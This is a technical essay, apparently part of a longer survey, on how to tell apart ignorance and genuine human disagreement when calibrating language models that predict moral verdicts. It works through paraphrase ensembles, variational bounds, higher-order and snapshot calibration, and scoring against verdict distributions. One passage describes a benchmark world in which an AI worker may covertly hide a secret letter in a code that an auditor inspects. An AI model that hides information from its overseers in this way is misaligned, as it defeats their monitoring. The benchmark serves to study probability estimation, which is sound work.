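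On trivia questions, the score for ambiguous input predicted wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.705 for Llama 3 8B and 0.761 for Gemma 3 27B. The score for knowledge gaps was at chance, at 0.499 and 0.498. On school mathematics problems, most of the scores were near or below chance. These results make the scores' labels hard to accept. If the paraphrases really keep the meaning, a model that answers them differently probably lacks the knowledge to answer consistently, and its answers don't show that the question has several meanings. A lack of knowledge would also explain why the score for ambiguous input predicts errors. Nahum and colleagues describe this false positive.

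*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that models' moral verdicts can also change with the wording. By simple arithmetic, the verdicts with the highest entropy should reverse most often, whatever the cause of the entropy, so finding this pattern would not confirm that high entropy marks the truly contested cases.

A model computes probabilities from log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which are 0 when q is 0.5. If a new wording shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, a prediction of 0.5 moves to 0.73 or 0.27, so two wordings can give opposite verdicts. A prediction of 0.95 falls no lower than 0.87, so the verdict stays the same. The same arithmetic applies to the wedding, where the model may have learned a real split, and to the taxi ride, where it has learned nothing. A correlation between entropy and reversals therefore shows that predictions near 0.5 are easily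 reversed by rewording, but it doesn't explain why they are near 0.5.

Comparing the model with people would be more informative. If people also change their verdicts under the same wordings, the model may have learned a real effect of framing, but if only the model changes, its own processing is probably the cause. A relevant hint can also help. Telling the model that Iranian drivers often refuse payment out of politeness should move its probability for the taxi ride from 0.5 towards 0.96, whereas no true fact of that kind should change its probability for the wedding.

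### Adding an invented verdict

In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) keep the usual meanings of aleatoric and epistemic and point out that clarification ensembling reverses them. Their method applies to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the task from labelled cases, D, in the prompt. They assume that the model then behaves like a Bayesian who is unsure about a hidden quantity θ. For the taxi ride, θ could be whether local custom requires passengers to insist on paying.

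The model's aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the verdict y on case x once θ is known. Nobody can read θ out of a language model, so the method estimates this average from the model's outputs.

1. The program invents another case, z, often by rewording x.
2. The language model predicts a verdict, u, on the invented case.
3. The program adds z and u to the prompt and asks for the verdict on x again.
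4. It repeats this for each possible u and averages the entropies, weighted by how likely the model considers each u.

The result can't be lower than the model's aleatoric uncertainty:

E_u[H(y | x, D, z, u)] ≥ E_θ[H(y | x, θ)].

Learning θ in addition to u can only lower the average entropy of y or leave it unchanged. Once θ is known, u gives no further information about y, so the entropy given both equals the entropy given θ alone. The entropy given θ is therefore at most the average entropy given u. This inequality holds for any invented case, so the program tries several and keeps the lowest result. Subtracting that result from the total uncertainty gives a lower bound on the epistemic part.

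Suppose a model considers shares of 0.04 and 0.96 equally likely for the taxi ride, and the invented case is the ride itself. An invented verdict of "wrong" raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.92, and "not wrong" lowers it to 0.08. The entropy is 0.39 bits either way. This is above the true 0.24, as an upper bound should be, and implies at least 0.61 bits of epistemic uncertainty, compared with the exact figure of 0.76. An invented case whose verdict revealed for certain whether the custom applies would lower the bound to 0.24. If a model is sure of an even split over the wedding, an invented verdict doesn't change its prediction, so the bound stays at 1 bit and none of the uncertainty is epistemic.

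This closely resembles the pair prediction of Johnson and colleagues. But their model learns from real pairs of human verdicts, whereas here no one checks whether the language model's response to an invented verdict is reasonable. If the model is wrongly certain that people are evenly divided over the taxi ride, the invented verdict will not change its prediction and the bound will be 1 bit. The inequality limits only the uncertainty that the model attributes to people, which may differ from their actual disagreement.

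Language models also violate the Bayesian assumption. Their predictions often depend on the order of the examples, which a Bayesian's wouldn't, so the program shuffles the examples and averages the results. A Bayesian's prediction also stays the same on average after she imagines a verdict, so the program discards invented cases that shift the model's average prediction too far. Jayasekera and colleagues note that passing this check doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

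In simulations, the epistemic score fell as the prompt included more examples, and it was lowest for inputs near those examples. In a harder test, the method had to detect questions drawn from an unfamiliar dataset. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the epistemic score did this better than total uncertainty in four of six dataset combinations and worse in the other two.

### The catered food

Jayasekera and colleagues also tried the method on 60 moral questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Each question describes two acts and asks which are "clearly morally wrong" by ordinary American standards as of 2020. They removed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest.

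| Questions kept | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 41 | 68.33% |
| 54, after removing the highest total uncertainty | 38 | 70.37% |
| 54, after removing the highest aleatoric score | 39 | 72.22% |

They present this as preliminary evidence that the aleatoric score is the better filter. But the two filters differ by only one correct answer, and they also differed by one answer in a matching test on 60 computer science questions. These samples are too small to show which filter is better.

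Among the questions kept using the total score, the one with the highest aleatoric score included the act "I protected the catered food from my cold". Jayasekera and colleagues explain that the act was not wrong if the narrator stayed away from the event, but could have been wrong if the narrator attended and merely stood back from the food, because germs might still have reached it.

That plausibly explains why the question is hard, but it describes a missing fact. Readers who learned whether the narrator attended might all agree, so the item is closer to the taxi ride without a city than to the wedding, and it is not evidence of moral indeterminacy. The exam also does not record how many people would give each answer. Each question has one official answer and asks only about clearly wrong acts, so a high aleatoric score could equally mean that the model failed to understand a short, odd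 sentence. The bound allows for this, since any ignorance that an invented case fails to remove stays in the aleatoric score.

### Why good results on trivia don't carry over

Many uncertainty scores for language models have done well on trivia. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why this success depends on questions having only one correct answer. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's prediction p from the true distribution of answers p\*, so the total splits as

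cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + D(p\*‖p).

When only one answer is correct, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. High entropy then guarantees a large divergence. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.72 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.8, so the divergence is at least −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. When the model gives one of two answers a probability of at least 0.95, its error is at most 0.07 bits if that answer is right and at least 4.3 bits if it is wrong. A model with a low average error can't often be wrong by that much. If its average error is 0.2 bits and half of its predictions are this confident, at least 91% of the confident ones must be right. Entropy therefore tracks error on trivia, and similar reasoning applies to disagreement within an ensemble.

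Neither guarantee holds when the true distribution can be spread over several answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction, one possible true distribution makes the divergence zero and another makes it at least log K, where K is the number of answers. For example, if a model predicts 0.5, the divergence is zero when people divide evenly, as over the wedding, and 1 bit when everybody condemns the act. No formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish these two cases. Disagreement between models isn't a reliable measure of error either, because their average can be exactly right, as it was for the ensemble trained on two age groups.

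A score without a guarantee may still work in practice, so they tested several. They took 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, all with more than one possible answer, and estimated the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they counted 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, or shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They then calculated how often each score ranked the question with the larger true error above the other in a pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, except for the bottom row, which combines Llama with two other models.

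| Uncertainty score | Trivia with one answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement between three language models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On the most ambiguous questions, higher values on several uncertainty scores went with lower error. Newer and larger models might do better, but the argument about predictions doesn't depend on model size.

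The main doubt is about the reference, which comes from counts of Wikipedia sentences rather than a survey. Nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited data would reproduce those counts. Errors in the reference would push every score towards 0.5 and exaggerate the collapse. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in other text collections, and altering the reference didn't change their conclusion, so the collapse is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. All of the questions were factual, though, and a moral version could use repeated human verdicts as a better reference.

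### Adding labels for ambiguity

If a prediction alone doesn't show whether a question is ambiguous, the developer can supply that information separately. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether this makes errors easier to predict. They collected answers from five language models, with six uncertainty scores for each answer, and trained a small network to predict from the scores whether an answer was wrong. The main alternative used one network specialised in ambiguous questions and another in unambiguous ones, combined according to how ambiguous the question was.

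The measure below is 0 if the program does no better using the predictions than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if the predictions lead it to reject every wrong answer before any correct one. The figures are for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Scores used | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Entropy of grouped answers | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
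| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA | Entropy of grouped answers | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| NCQA | All six | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.967 |

Information about ambiguity helped in every row, though only slightly where the network already had all six scores. Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The predictor may also pick up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. On TriviaQA, one weak score rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but fell to 0.196 with the labels, which is hard to explain if ambiguity is what helped. But the TriviaQA labels came from a language model and may be poor. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions that they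 report, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

NCQA is the closest of the three datasets to moral verdicts. It consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The jump to 0.967 is trivial because both "yes" and "no" are accepted when a question is labelled ambiguous, so the label guarantees that the model's answer counts as correct. A moral test that accepted either verdict on every contested case would produce the same jump without measuring whether the model could predict how people's verdicts divide.

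The study also shows that the usual scores are poor at detecting ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the entropy of grouped answers distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state reached 0.73, though it required labelled examples. The internal state evidently contains some information about ambiguity that doesn't appear in the spread of the model's answers.

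These were again factual questions, and their labels don't transfer directly to morality, where nobody has a list of the indeterminate cases. Researchers can instead collect several people's verdicts on each case and label it as contested or agreed on in a stated population.

They could also let both people and models decline to choose. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 readers firmly condemn an act and 500 firmly excuse it, while for another act 100 condemn, 100 excuse and 800 can't decide. If readers have to pick a verdict, both acts may produce an even split. If they can also answer "I can't decide", 800 would choose that answer for the second act and none would for the first.

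A language model's use of the third answer, "can't decide", should also be compared with people's. A model may avoid this answer because its training favoured definite replies, or choose it too often because its training discouraged taking sides. If 80% of readers can't decide about a case but the model gives each of the two verdicts a probability of about 0.5, it wrongly predicts that nearly all readers would pick a verdict and split evenly between the two.

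## How to judge calibration for each kind of uncertainty

A verdict model that always predicts 0.5 passes an ordinary calibration check both in the divided world, where people split evenly on every case, and in the unanimous world, where everybody condemns half of the acts and nobody condemns the rest. The squared error of the predictions shows what the check leaves out. Suppose a model gives the same prediction q to every case in a group, and let P again be the true share of people who would say "wrong" about a case picked at random from that group. Then

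E[(P − q)²] = Var(P) + (E[P] − q)².

An ordinary calibration check estimates only the last term, which compares the prediction with the group's average share. Var(P) measures how much the true shares differ among cases that the model treats alike. Johnson and colleagues call this kind of error *grouping loss*. If the model always predicts 0.5, the last term is zero in both worlds. The grouping loss is zero in the divided world and 0.25 in the unanimous one, where every prediction is off from the true share by 0.5.

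A developer therefore also needs to compare the verdict probability with the verdict distribution, and the model's estimate of its own ignorance with the size of its prediction errors.

### Scoring against the majority verdict

Developers sometimes reduce the verdicts on each case to the majority label, then test calibration against those labels. This penalises a model for predicting disagreement correctly. Suppose 60% of people would say "wrong" about each of 1,000 cases, and a model predicts 0.6 for all of them. If the whole population votes, the majority label is "wrong" in every case, so the model looks badly underconfident.

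The size of the apparent error depends on how many judges vote on each case.

| Judges per case | Cases with a "wrong" majority | Apparent underconfidence of a correct 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.08 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.25 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.38 |
| Everybody | 100% | 0.40 |

When a test compares predictions with the majority verdict, collecting more verdicts makes a correct prediction of 0.6 look more underconfident. A developer who then rescales the outputs to close the gap will push 0.6 towards 1 and lose the information that 40% of people disagree. Scoring each verdict separately avoids this problem. The correct prediction of 0.6 then scores better, with an average cross-entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 2.67 bits for a prediction of 0.99.

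The majority label is the right target when a developer wants to predict the majority's verdict. For example, a forum that hides a post whenever most readers would object needs the probability that a majority objects, which may be close to 1 when the share who object is 0.6. The developer should train and test the model on majority labels and not read its output as a verdict probability.

A score that accepts any valid answer can hide a badly wrong probability distribution over those answers. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Each model answered "heads" in all ten runs, five of which specified a fair coin, and gave that answer an average token probability of at least 0.998. Both models scored perfectly on validity because "heads" is always a valid result, but their token probabilities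 were far from the true probability of 0.5. The prompts asked for an outcome, not a probability, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were wrong about the odds.

### Scoring against the verdict distribution

To judge how well a model predicts disagreement, the developer should compare its output with the verdict distribution, p\*(x). With two verdicts, the simplest score is the absolute difference between the predicted and true shares of either one. With more verdicts, the developer adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. Suppose 10% of readers judge an act wrong, 10% judge it not wrong and 80% can't decide, but the model gives "wrong" and "not wrong" a probability of 0.5 each. The score is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8, close to the maximum error of 1.

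The choice of score affects which errors matter most. Predicting 0.5 when the true share is 0.6 and predicting 0.9 when it is 1 are equally bad by absolute or squared distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.03 bits for the first error and 0.15 bits for the second, so it penalises underconfidence in near-unanimous cases more heavily.

All of these scores are defined against the true share, but a developer has only a sample of verdicts. With ten judges on an evenly split case, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. Even a model that correctly predicts 0.5 will miss the observed share by 0.12 on average. On a case that everybody condemns, sampling adds no error. Small panels therefore make an accurate model look worst on the cases that divide people most.

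Squared error has a simple correction. If s is the observed share among n judges, the expected squared distance between the prediction and s is

(q − p\*)² + p\*(1 − p\*)/n.

The second term is sampling noise, and s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for many evenly split cases with ten judges each. The average squared distance between its prediction and the observed shares will be about 0.035. Subtracting the noise of 0.025 leaves 0.01, which is the square of the model's actual error, 0.1. The correction is reliable only when averaged over many cases, and for a single case the result can be negative.

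Comparing two models is easier than measuring how good either one is. Each model's average cross-entropy on individual verdicts includes the entropy of the true distribution, which is the same for both models and cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Even with one verdict per case, the developer can therefore tell which model predicts the verdict distribution better, but not how much either could still improve.

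A score is also meaningless until the developer specifies the population and the frames. The next table shows the scores for one prediction, 0.5, against several targets from earlier examples.

| Case and verdict | Whose verdicts, under which wording | True share | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groom's friend, "wrong" | All adults | 0.50 | 0 |
| Groom's friend, "wrong" | Adults over fifty | 0.95 | 0.45 |
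| Groom's friend, "wrong" | Younger adults | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Closing part of the firm, "permissible" | Both wordings, equally often | 0.50 | 0 |
| Closing part of the firm, "permissible" | "Seven keep their jobs" | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The same predicted probability can be perfect or badly wrong, depending on the target it is scored against. A report of a calibration score should therefore state who judged the cases, how the researchers recruited them, what the judges knew, which answers they could give, and which wordings they saw and how often. Otherwise a developer can improve the score by changing the survey instead of the model.

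### When a predicted curve is calibrated

A model's average predictions can all be correct while its estimate of its own ignorance is wrong. Testing that estimate requires the model to output it, for example as a second-order distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues call such a model *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases that receive a given curve, the true verdict distributions are spread exactly as the curve predicts. If a model gives the flat curve to 1,000 cases, about 100 should have true shares between 0 and 0.1, about 100 between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1. If all 1,000 shares are close to 0.5, the model's estimate of its ignorance is too high, even though its average prediction is right.

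The main theorem follows almost directly from the definition. If the predicted curve and the real spread of shares are identical, any average over one equals the same average over the other. The model's aleatoric estimate, E[H(P)], therefore equals the average entropy of the true verdict distributions in the group. Its epistemic estimate, the mutual information, equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. The theorem requires no assumption about how verdicts relate to descriptions of cases.

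A model can estimate aleatoric uncertainty correctly and still predict the wrong share of verdicts, so checking that estimate alone is not a sufficient test. Suppose a model is certain that 4% of people who grew up in Iran would condemn the taxi passenger, when the true share is 96%. Entropy is the same for 0.04 and 0.96, so the model's aleatoric estimate of 0.24 bits is exactly right, although its prediction is off by 92 percentage points. Ahdritz and colleagues give a similar counterexample and prove that a model is higher-order calibrated if and only if its aleatoric estimates are right for every concave measure of spread, including measures that treat "wrong" and "not wrong" differently.

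### Approximating the curve with snapshots

Nobody observes the true shares, so a developer can't check the definition directly but can collect *snapshots*, each consisting of k verdicts drawn independently on the same case. The developer then compares how often snapshots contain zero, one, two or more "wrong" verdicts with the frequencies implied by the model's curve. If they match for every group, the model has *kth-order calibration*. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the property that pair prediction is meant to achieve.

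As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches higher-order calibration. Ahdritz and colleagues measure the gap between two curves with the Wasserstein distance, so a gap of 0.1 means the shares have to move by 0.1 on average. When there are two possible verdicts, the distribution of snapshot shares lies within 1/(2√k) of the true curve. That bound is 0.35 for two verdicts per case, 0.16 for ten and 0.05 for 100, so halving it takes four times as many.

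The gap can be large when k is small. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group in which every true probability is exactly 0.5. A quarter of the pairs then have a share of 0, half have a share of 0.5 and a quarter have a share of 1. A curve that copies those frequencies fits the pairs perfectly but is 0.25 away from the truth, because the shares of 0 and 1 come from two judges agreeing by chance, not from agreement in the population.

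Pairs can still give accurate summaries of the curve. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that snapshots of k verdicts determine the first k moments of the true shares, which are the averages of P, P² and so on up to P^k. To estimate the average of P^m, the developer considers every way to pick m verdicts from a snapshot, finds the fraction of picks in which all m verdicts are "wrong", and averages this fraction over the group.

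The same paper describes a procedure that adds a curve to an ordinary model without retraining it.

1. The developers train a verdict model in the usual way.
2. They group held-out cases by the model's prediction, for example putting all predictions between 0.45 and 0.55 together.
3. They collect k independent verdicts on each of many cases in every group.
4. They convert each snapshot into a share, so seven "wrong" verdicts out of ten become 0.7.
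5. They replace the group's single prediction with the whole list of shares, weighted equally.

A new case with an original prediction of 0.52 then receives the list for its group. If most of the shares in the list are near 0.5, people are divided on most cases in that group. If most are near 0 or 1, the original model had grouped together cases on which people largely agree.

The required number of snapshots is considerable. For two verdicts, the guarantee calls for at least

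2((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

snapshots in each group, where δ is the chance of failure and ε is the tolerated distance, on a scale that counts a difference of 0.05 in the shares as 0.1. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,120 snapshots, or 21,200 verdicts for one group. The resulting curve would be close to the distribution of ten-judge shares, which still differs from the distribution of true shares.

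### An example with 340 disagreements

A developer who needs only the two parts of the uncertainty, not the whole curve, needs far fewer verdicts. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend measuring spread by 4p(1 − p) for most practical purposes. Like entropy, it is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when people split evenly, and the two measures never differ by more than 0.15. It requires only the first two moments, so pairs of verdicts are enough. Their guarantee for entropy needs longer snapshots, and the number of snapshots grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks.

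Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for 1,000 cases, and two independently chosen judges give a verdict on each. They disagree on 340 cases.

1. If the true share is p, two judges disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of 2p(1 − p) over the group is therefore about 0.34.
2. Doubling this gives the average of 4p(1 − p), so the aleatoric part is 0.68.
3. The total for a prediction of 0.5 is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.
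4. The remainder, 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, is the epistemic part.

The last step assumes that about half of the 2,000 verdicts are "wrong". If 60% were "wrong", 0.04 of the 0.32 remainder would come from an ordinary calibration error and 0.28 from differences between the cases. The remainder equals four times the average squared error of a 0.5 prediction, whatever the average share is, so in either case the model's predictions typically miss the true share by √(0.32/4), or about 0.28.

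These figures can test the curve that a model reports for the group.

| Reported curve | Pairs expected to disagree | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50), narrow peak | 495 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 333 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), U-shaped | 83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| *Observed* | *340* | *0.68* | *0.32* |

A model that reports the narrow peak predicts that people are evenly divided on every case, which would produce less agreement within pairs of judges than the data show. The U-shape predicts too much agreement. Of the three curves, only the flat one is consistent with the data, but the earlier mixture of shares at 0.21 and 0.79 fits the pairs equally well. A third judge per case would not separate these two, because both are symmetric around 0.5. With four judges, the flat curve predicts that 20% of panels will split two against two, while the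 mixture predicts 17%.

How many pairs does a group need? Ahdritz and colleagues give a sufficient number for estimating the aleatoric part to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

N ≥ 128(4 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, this is 128 × 5.77/0.01, or about 73,800 pairs. Few moral surveys are large enough to check even one group this way.

The bound is so high because it first guarantees the accuracy of the whole distribution of snapshots and then derives the aleatoric part from it. Applying the same kind of inequality (Hoeffding's) directly to the disagreement rate gives a bound of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² pairs, or 738 for the same accuracy, so the 1,000 pairs in the example are enough. The estimate of the aleatoric part then has an ordinary standard error of 0.03, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.74. A developer with ten groups would need roughly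 10,000 pairs in total to reach this accuracy in each group, and somewhat more to be confident about all ten at once.

### Longer snapshots in an image test

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their procedure on CIFAR-10H, the set of photographs with at least 50 human labels each that Johnson and colleagues also used. They trained an ordinary network on 45,000 other photographs with one label each, then sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs into 100 groups by the network's top class and the probability it assigned to that class. They used snapshots from half of the photographs to build a list of label distributions for each group, and tested the procedure on the other half.

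The table shows how far each method's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was from the average entropy of the human labels in the same group. An epinet is a small network added to a larger one to represent its uncertainty.

| Method | Aleatoric error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Snapshots of 1 | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 2 | 0.307 | 91.2% |
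| Snapshots of 5 | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 10 | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| Snapshots of 50 | 0.026 | 91.2% |

Longer snapshots cut the error by a factor of almost 20 without changing the accuracy, so accuracy does not show how well a model separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The comparison with the ensemble is uneven because the ensemble was trained without repeated labels.

Pairs of labels did no better than the ensemble here, but the test used them inefficiently. It treated each pair as a complete distribution, so an image that divides people evenly between two classes looked unanimous half the time. Doubling the disagreement rate, as in the example of the 340 disagreements, corrects for this.

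The absolute errors are harder to interpret. A single label has no spread, so a model built from one-label snapshots should estimate zero entropy everywhere, and its average error should equal the average true entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues give that average as 0.17, but the reported error is 0.501, so the two figures were presumably calculated differently.

The individual photographs give some reason to trust the separation. Those with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, which people still recognised easily. The most aleatoric ones were mostly blurred or ambiguous, but they included a cat in somebody's arms, which doesn't look ambiguous but did divide the people who labelled it. A moral verdict model might likewise detect disagreement that its developers would not expect from reading the story.

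### Checks for models without a curve

Many verdict models output only a probability. A developer can still test whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance by adding labels on similar cases and checking whether predictions improve. For the taxi ride, the developer might collect verdicts on 50 other scenes that involve taarof, such as a shopkeeper who refuses payment, then retrain the model and score it on new taxi scenes. For the wedding, the developer would collect verdicts on other friends who keep painful secrets. The numbers below are invented.

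| Held-out cases | True share | Prediction before and after | Cross-entropy before and after, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes like the taxi ride | 0.96 | 0.50, then 0.90 | 1.00, then 0.28 |
| Scenes like the wedding | 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 1.00, then 1.00 |

New labels don't change the entropy of the true distribution, so the whole drop of 0.72 bits comes from a smaller divergence between the model's predictions and that distribution. The initial divergence was therefore at least 0.72 bits, and was actually 0.76. This check works with one verdict per held-out case because it measures only the change.

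If new labels don't improve a model's predictions, that is less informative than an improvement. People may really be divided, or the model may be unable to use the labels, for instance because its input omits the city. More labels can even make predictions worse. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, models predicted whether a simulated paper would be accepted, given a description and between zero and 50 labelled examples in the prompt. With 50 examples instead of none, the average divergence from the true probability fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a model built to make decisions, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose language model. A developer who saw only Luna's results might have concluded that there was nothing left to learn about the task.

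If the model also scores the two kinds of uncertainty separately, the epistemic score should fall as the error falls, and the aleatoric score should stay about the same.

The other check applies to any model that gives a range, including a language model that outputs "between 45% and 55%". If a developer asks for 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the true share. A model with a curve can also give ranges. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that if the curves are higher-order calibrated, any region that holds 90% of a curve's mass will contain 90% of the true shares in its group. The region can have separate parts, such as the shares below 0.1 and those above 0.9 for the taxi ride.

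If a predicted curve is only approximately right, widening the region still guarantees a minimum coverage. Suppose the predicted and true curves differ by an average of 0.01 in the shares. Extending a 90% region by 0.1 in each direction then guarantees coverage of at least 90% − 0.01/0.1, or 80%.

Small panels complicate this check as well. Suppose a model gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.55 for the share of people who would say "wrong", in cases where people split evenly. The interval always contains the true share, but with ten judges the observed share falls inside it only when exactly five say "wrong", which happens 25% of the time. With 100 judges, it falls inside 73% of the time. The developer should therefore convert the prediction into a range of counts and check how often the observed counts fall within it. For example, a predicted share of 0.5 implies that between three and seven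 of ten judges will say "wrong" in 89% of cases.

A model can also achieve high coverage by stating wide intervals, since the range from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. A developer should report the average width alongside the coverage, and calculate both separately for different kinds of case. If a collection has 900 near-unanimous cases and 100 contested ones, a model can reach 90% coverage by covering every near-unanimous case without covering any contested ones.

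### A benchmark with known probabilities

With human verdicts, each of these checks estimates its target from a sample. Dai and colleagues built ProbabilityBench so that the target is known exactly. Its three simulated worlds concern peer review, companies that may default on their debts, and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. In each world, a program draws a full set of facts, applies a fixed rule to determine the outcome, and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The exact chance of each outcome can then be calculated from the probabilities of all the sets of facts that fit the memo.

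The leak shows how this works. A worker holds a secret letter and, with probability 0.5, hides it at a certain position in a 16-letter code. Otherwise the whole code is random. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at the relevant position is one of those eight. If the worker hid the secret, the chance of seeing that particular letter was 1/8. If not, it was 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

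(1/8)/(1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765.

Dai and colleagues know the true probability for every memo, so they can score each prediction by its divergence from that probability without drawing any outcomes. Among 16 current models with 25 labelled examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

The exact targets also show that other scores can mislead. A predictor that gives every simulated company the overall default rate of 21.1% is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. But in the version of that world with one financial factor hidden, the published entropies imply that 0.44 of its 0.74 bits of uncertainty are avoidable, because it ignores information in the memo. In another test, a program with access to the test answers matched 100% of the observed outcomes. Scored against the true probabilities,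 its expected accuracy was only 96.1%, while the best possible was 97.5%, because it copied the observed outcome even when chance had produced the less likely one.

*Multicalibration* requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. A moral version might require this for each country, age group and kind of story. When Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error from sampled outcomes, even the true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size, because the score is the largest discrepancy in any subgroup and chance always produces some. A developer can allow for this by simulating verdicts from the model's own predictions and calculating the error that a perfect model would get on the same number of cases.

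Their test of snapshots confirms the earlier warning about small k. They used 2,000 memos and fitted curves to snapshots of between one and 50 outcomes per memo. Curves fitted to short snapshots matched the snapshot frequencies closely but were much farther from the true probabilities. Longer snapshots narrowed the gap. A developer who has only human verdicts would see the close match but not the larger error.

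### Averages and individual cases

Even a perfectly calibrated curve describes only a group, not its individual members. In the group with 340 disagreements, the aleatoric part averaged 0.68. A mixture of 62% cases like the wedding, which score 1, and 38% cases like the taxi ride, which score 0.15, would produce that average, even though it is too low for the first kind of case and far too high for the second. Ahdritz and colleagues regard such averaging as unavoidable because the model doesn't distinguish the cases in a group.

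Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that output the distribution of true shares across the whole collection for every story would be perfectly higher-order calibrated, and its large epistemic score would be accurate, but it would make the same prediction for murder and jaywalking. Among models that pass the calibration checks, developers should prefer the one with the smallest grouping loss. They should also repeat the checks when the cases or the population change, since a guarantee for American stories doesn't extend to stories set in Tehran.

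None of these checks can show that a question has no definite answer. In ProbabilityBench, the exact probability of a leak can be 0.765, and no model could improve on it from the memo alone, yet the worker either hid the secret or did not. Similarly, in the wedding case, a model may predict the even split exactly and pass every test against held-out verdicts. To infer that the friend's silence is neither determinately wrong nor determinately permissible, we still need the premise that a stable split among suitable judges is evidence of indeterminacy.
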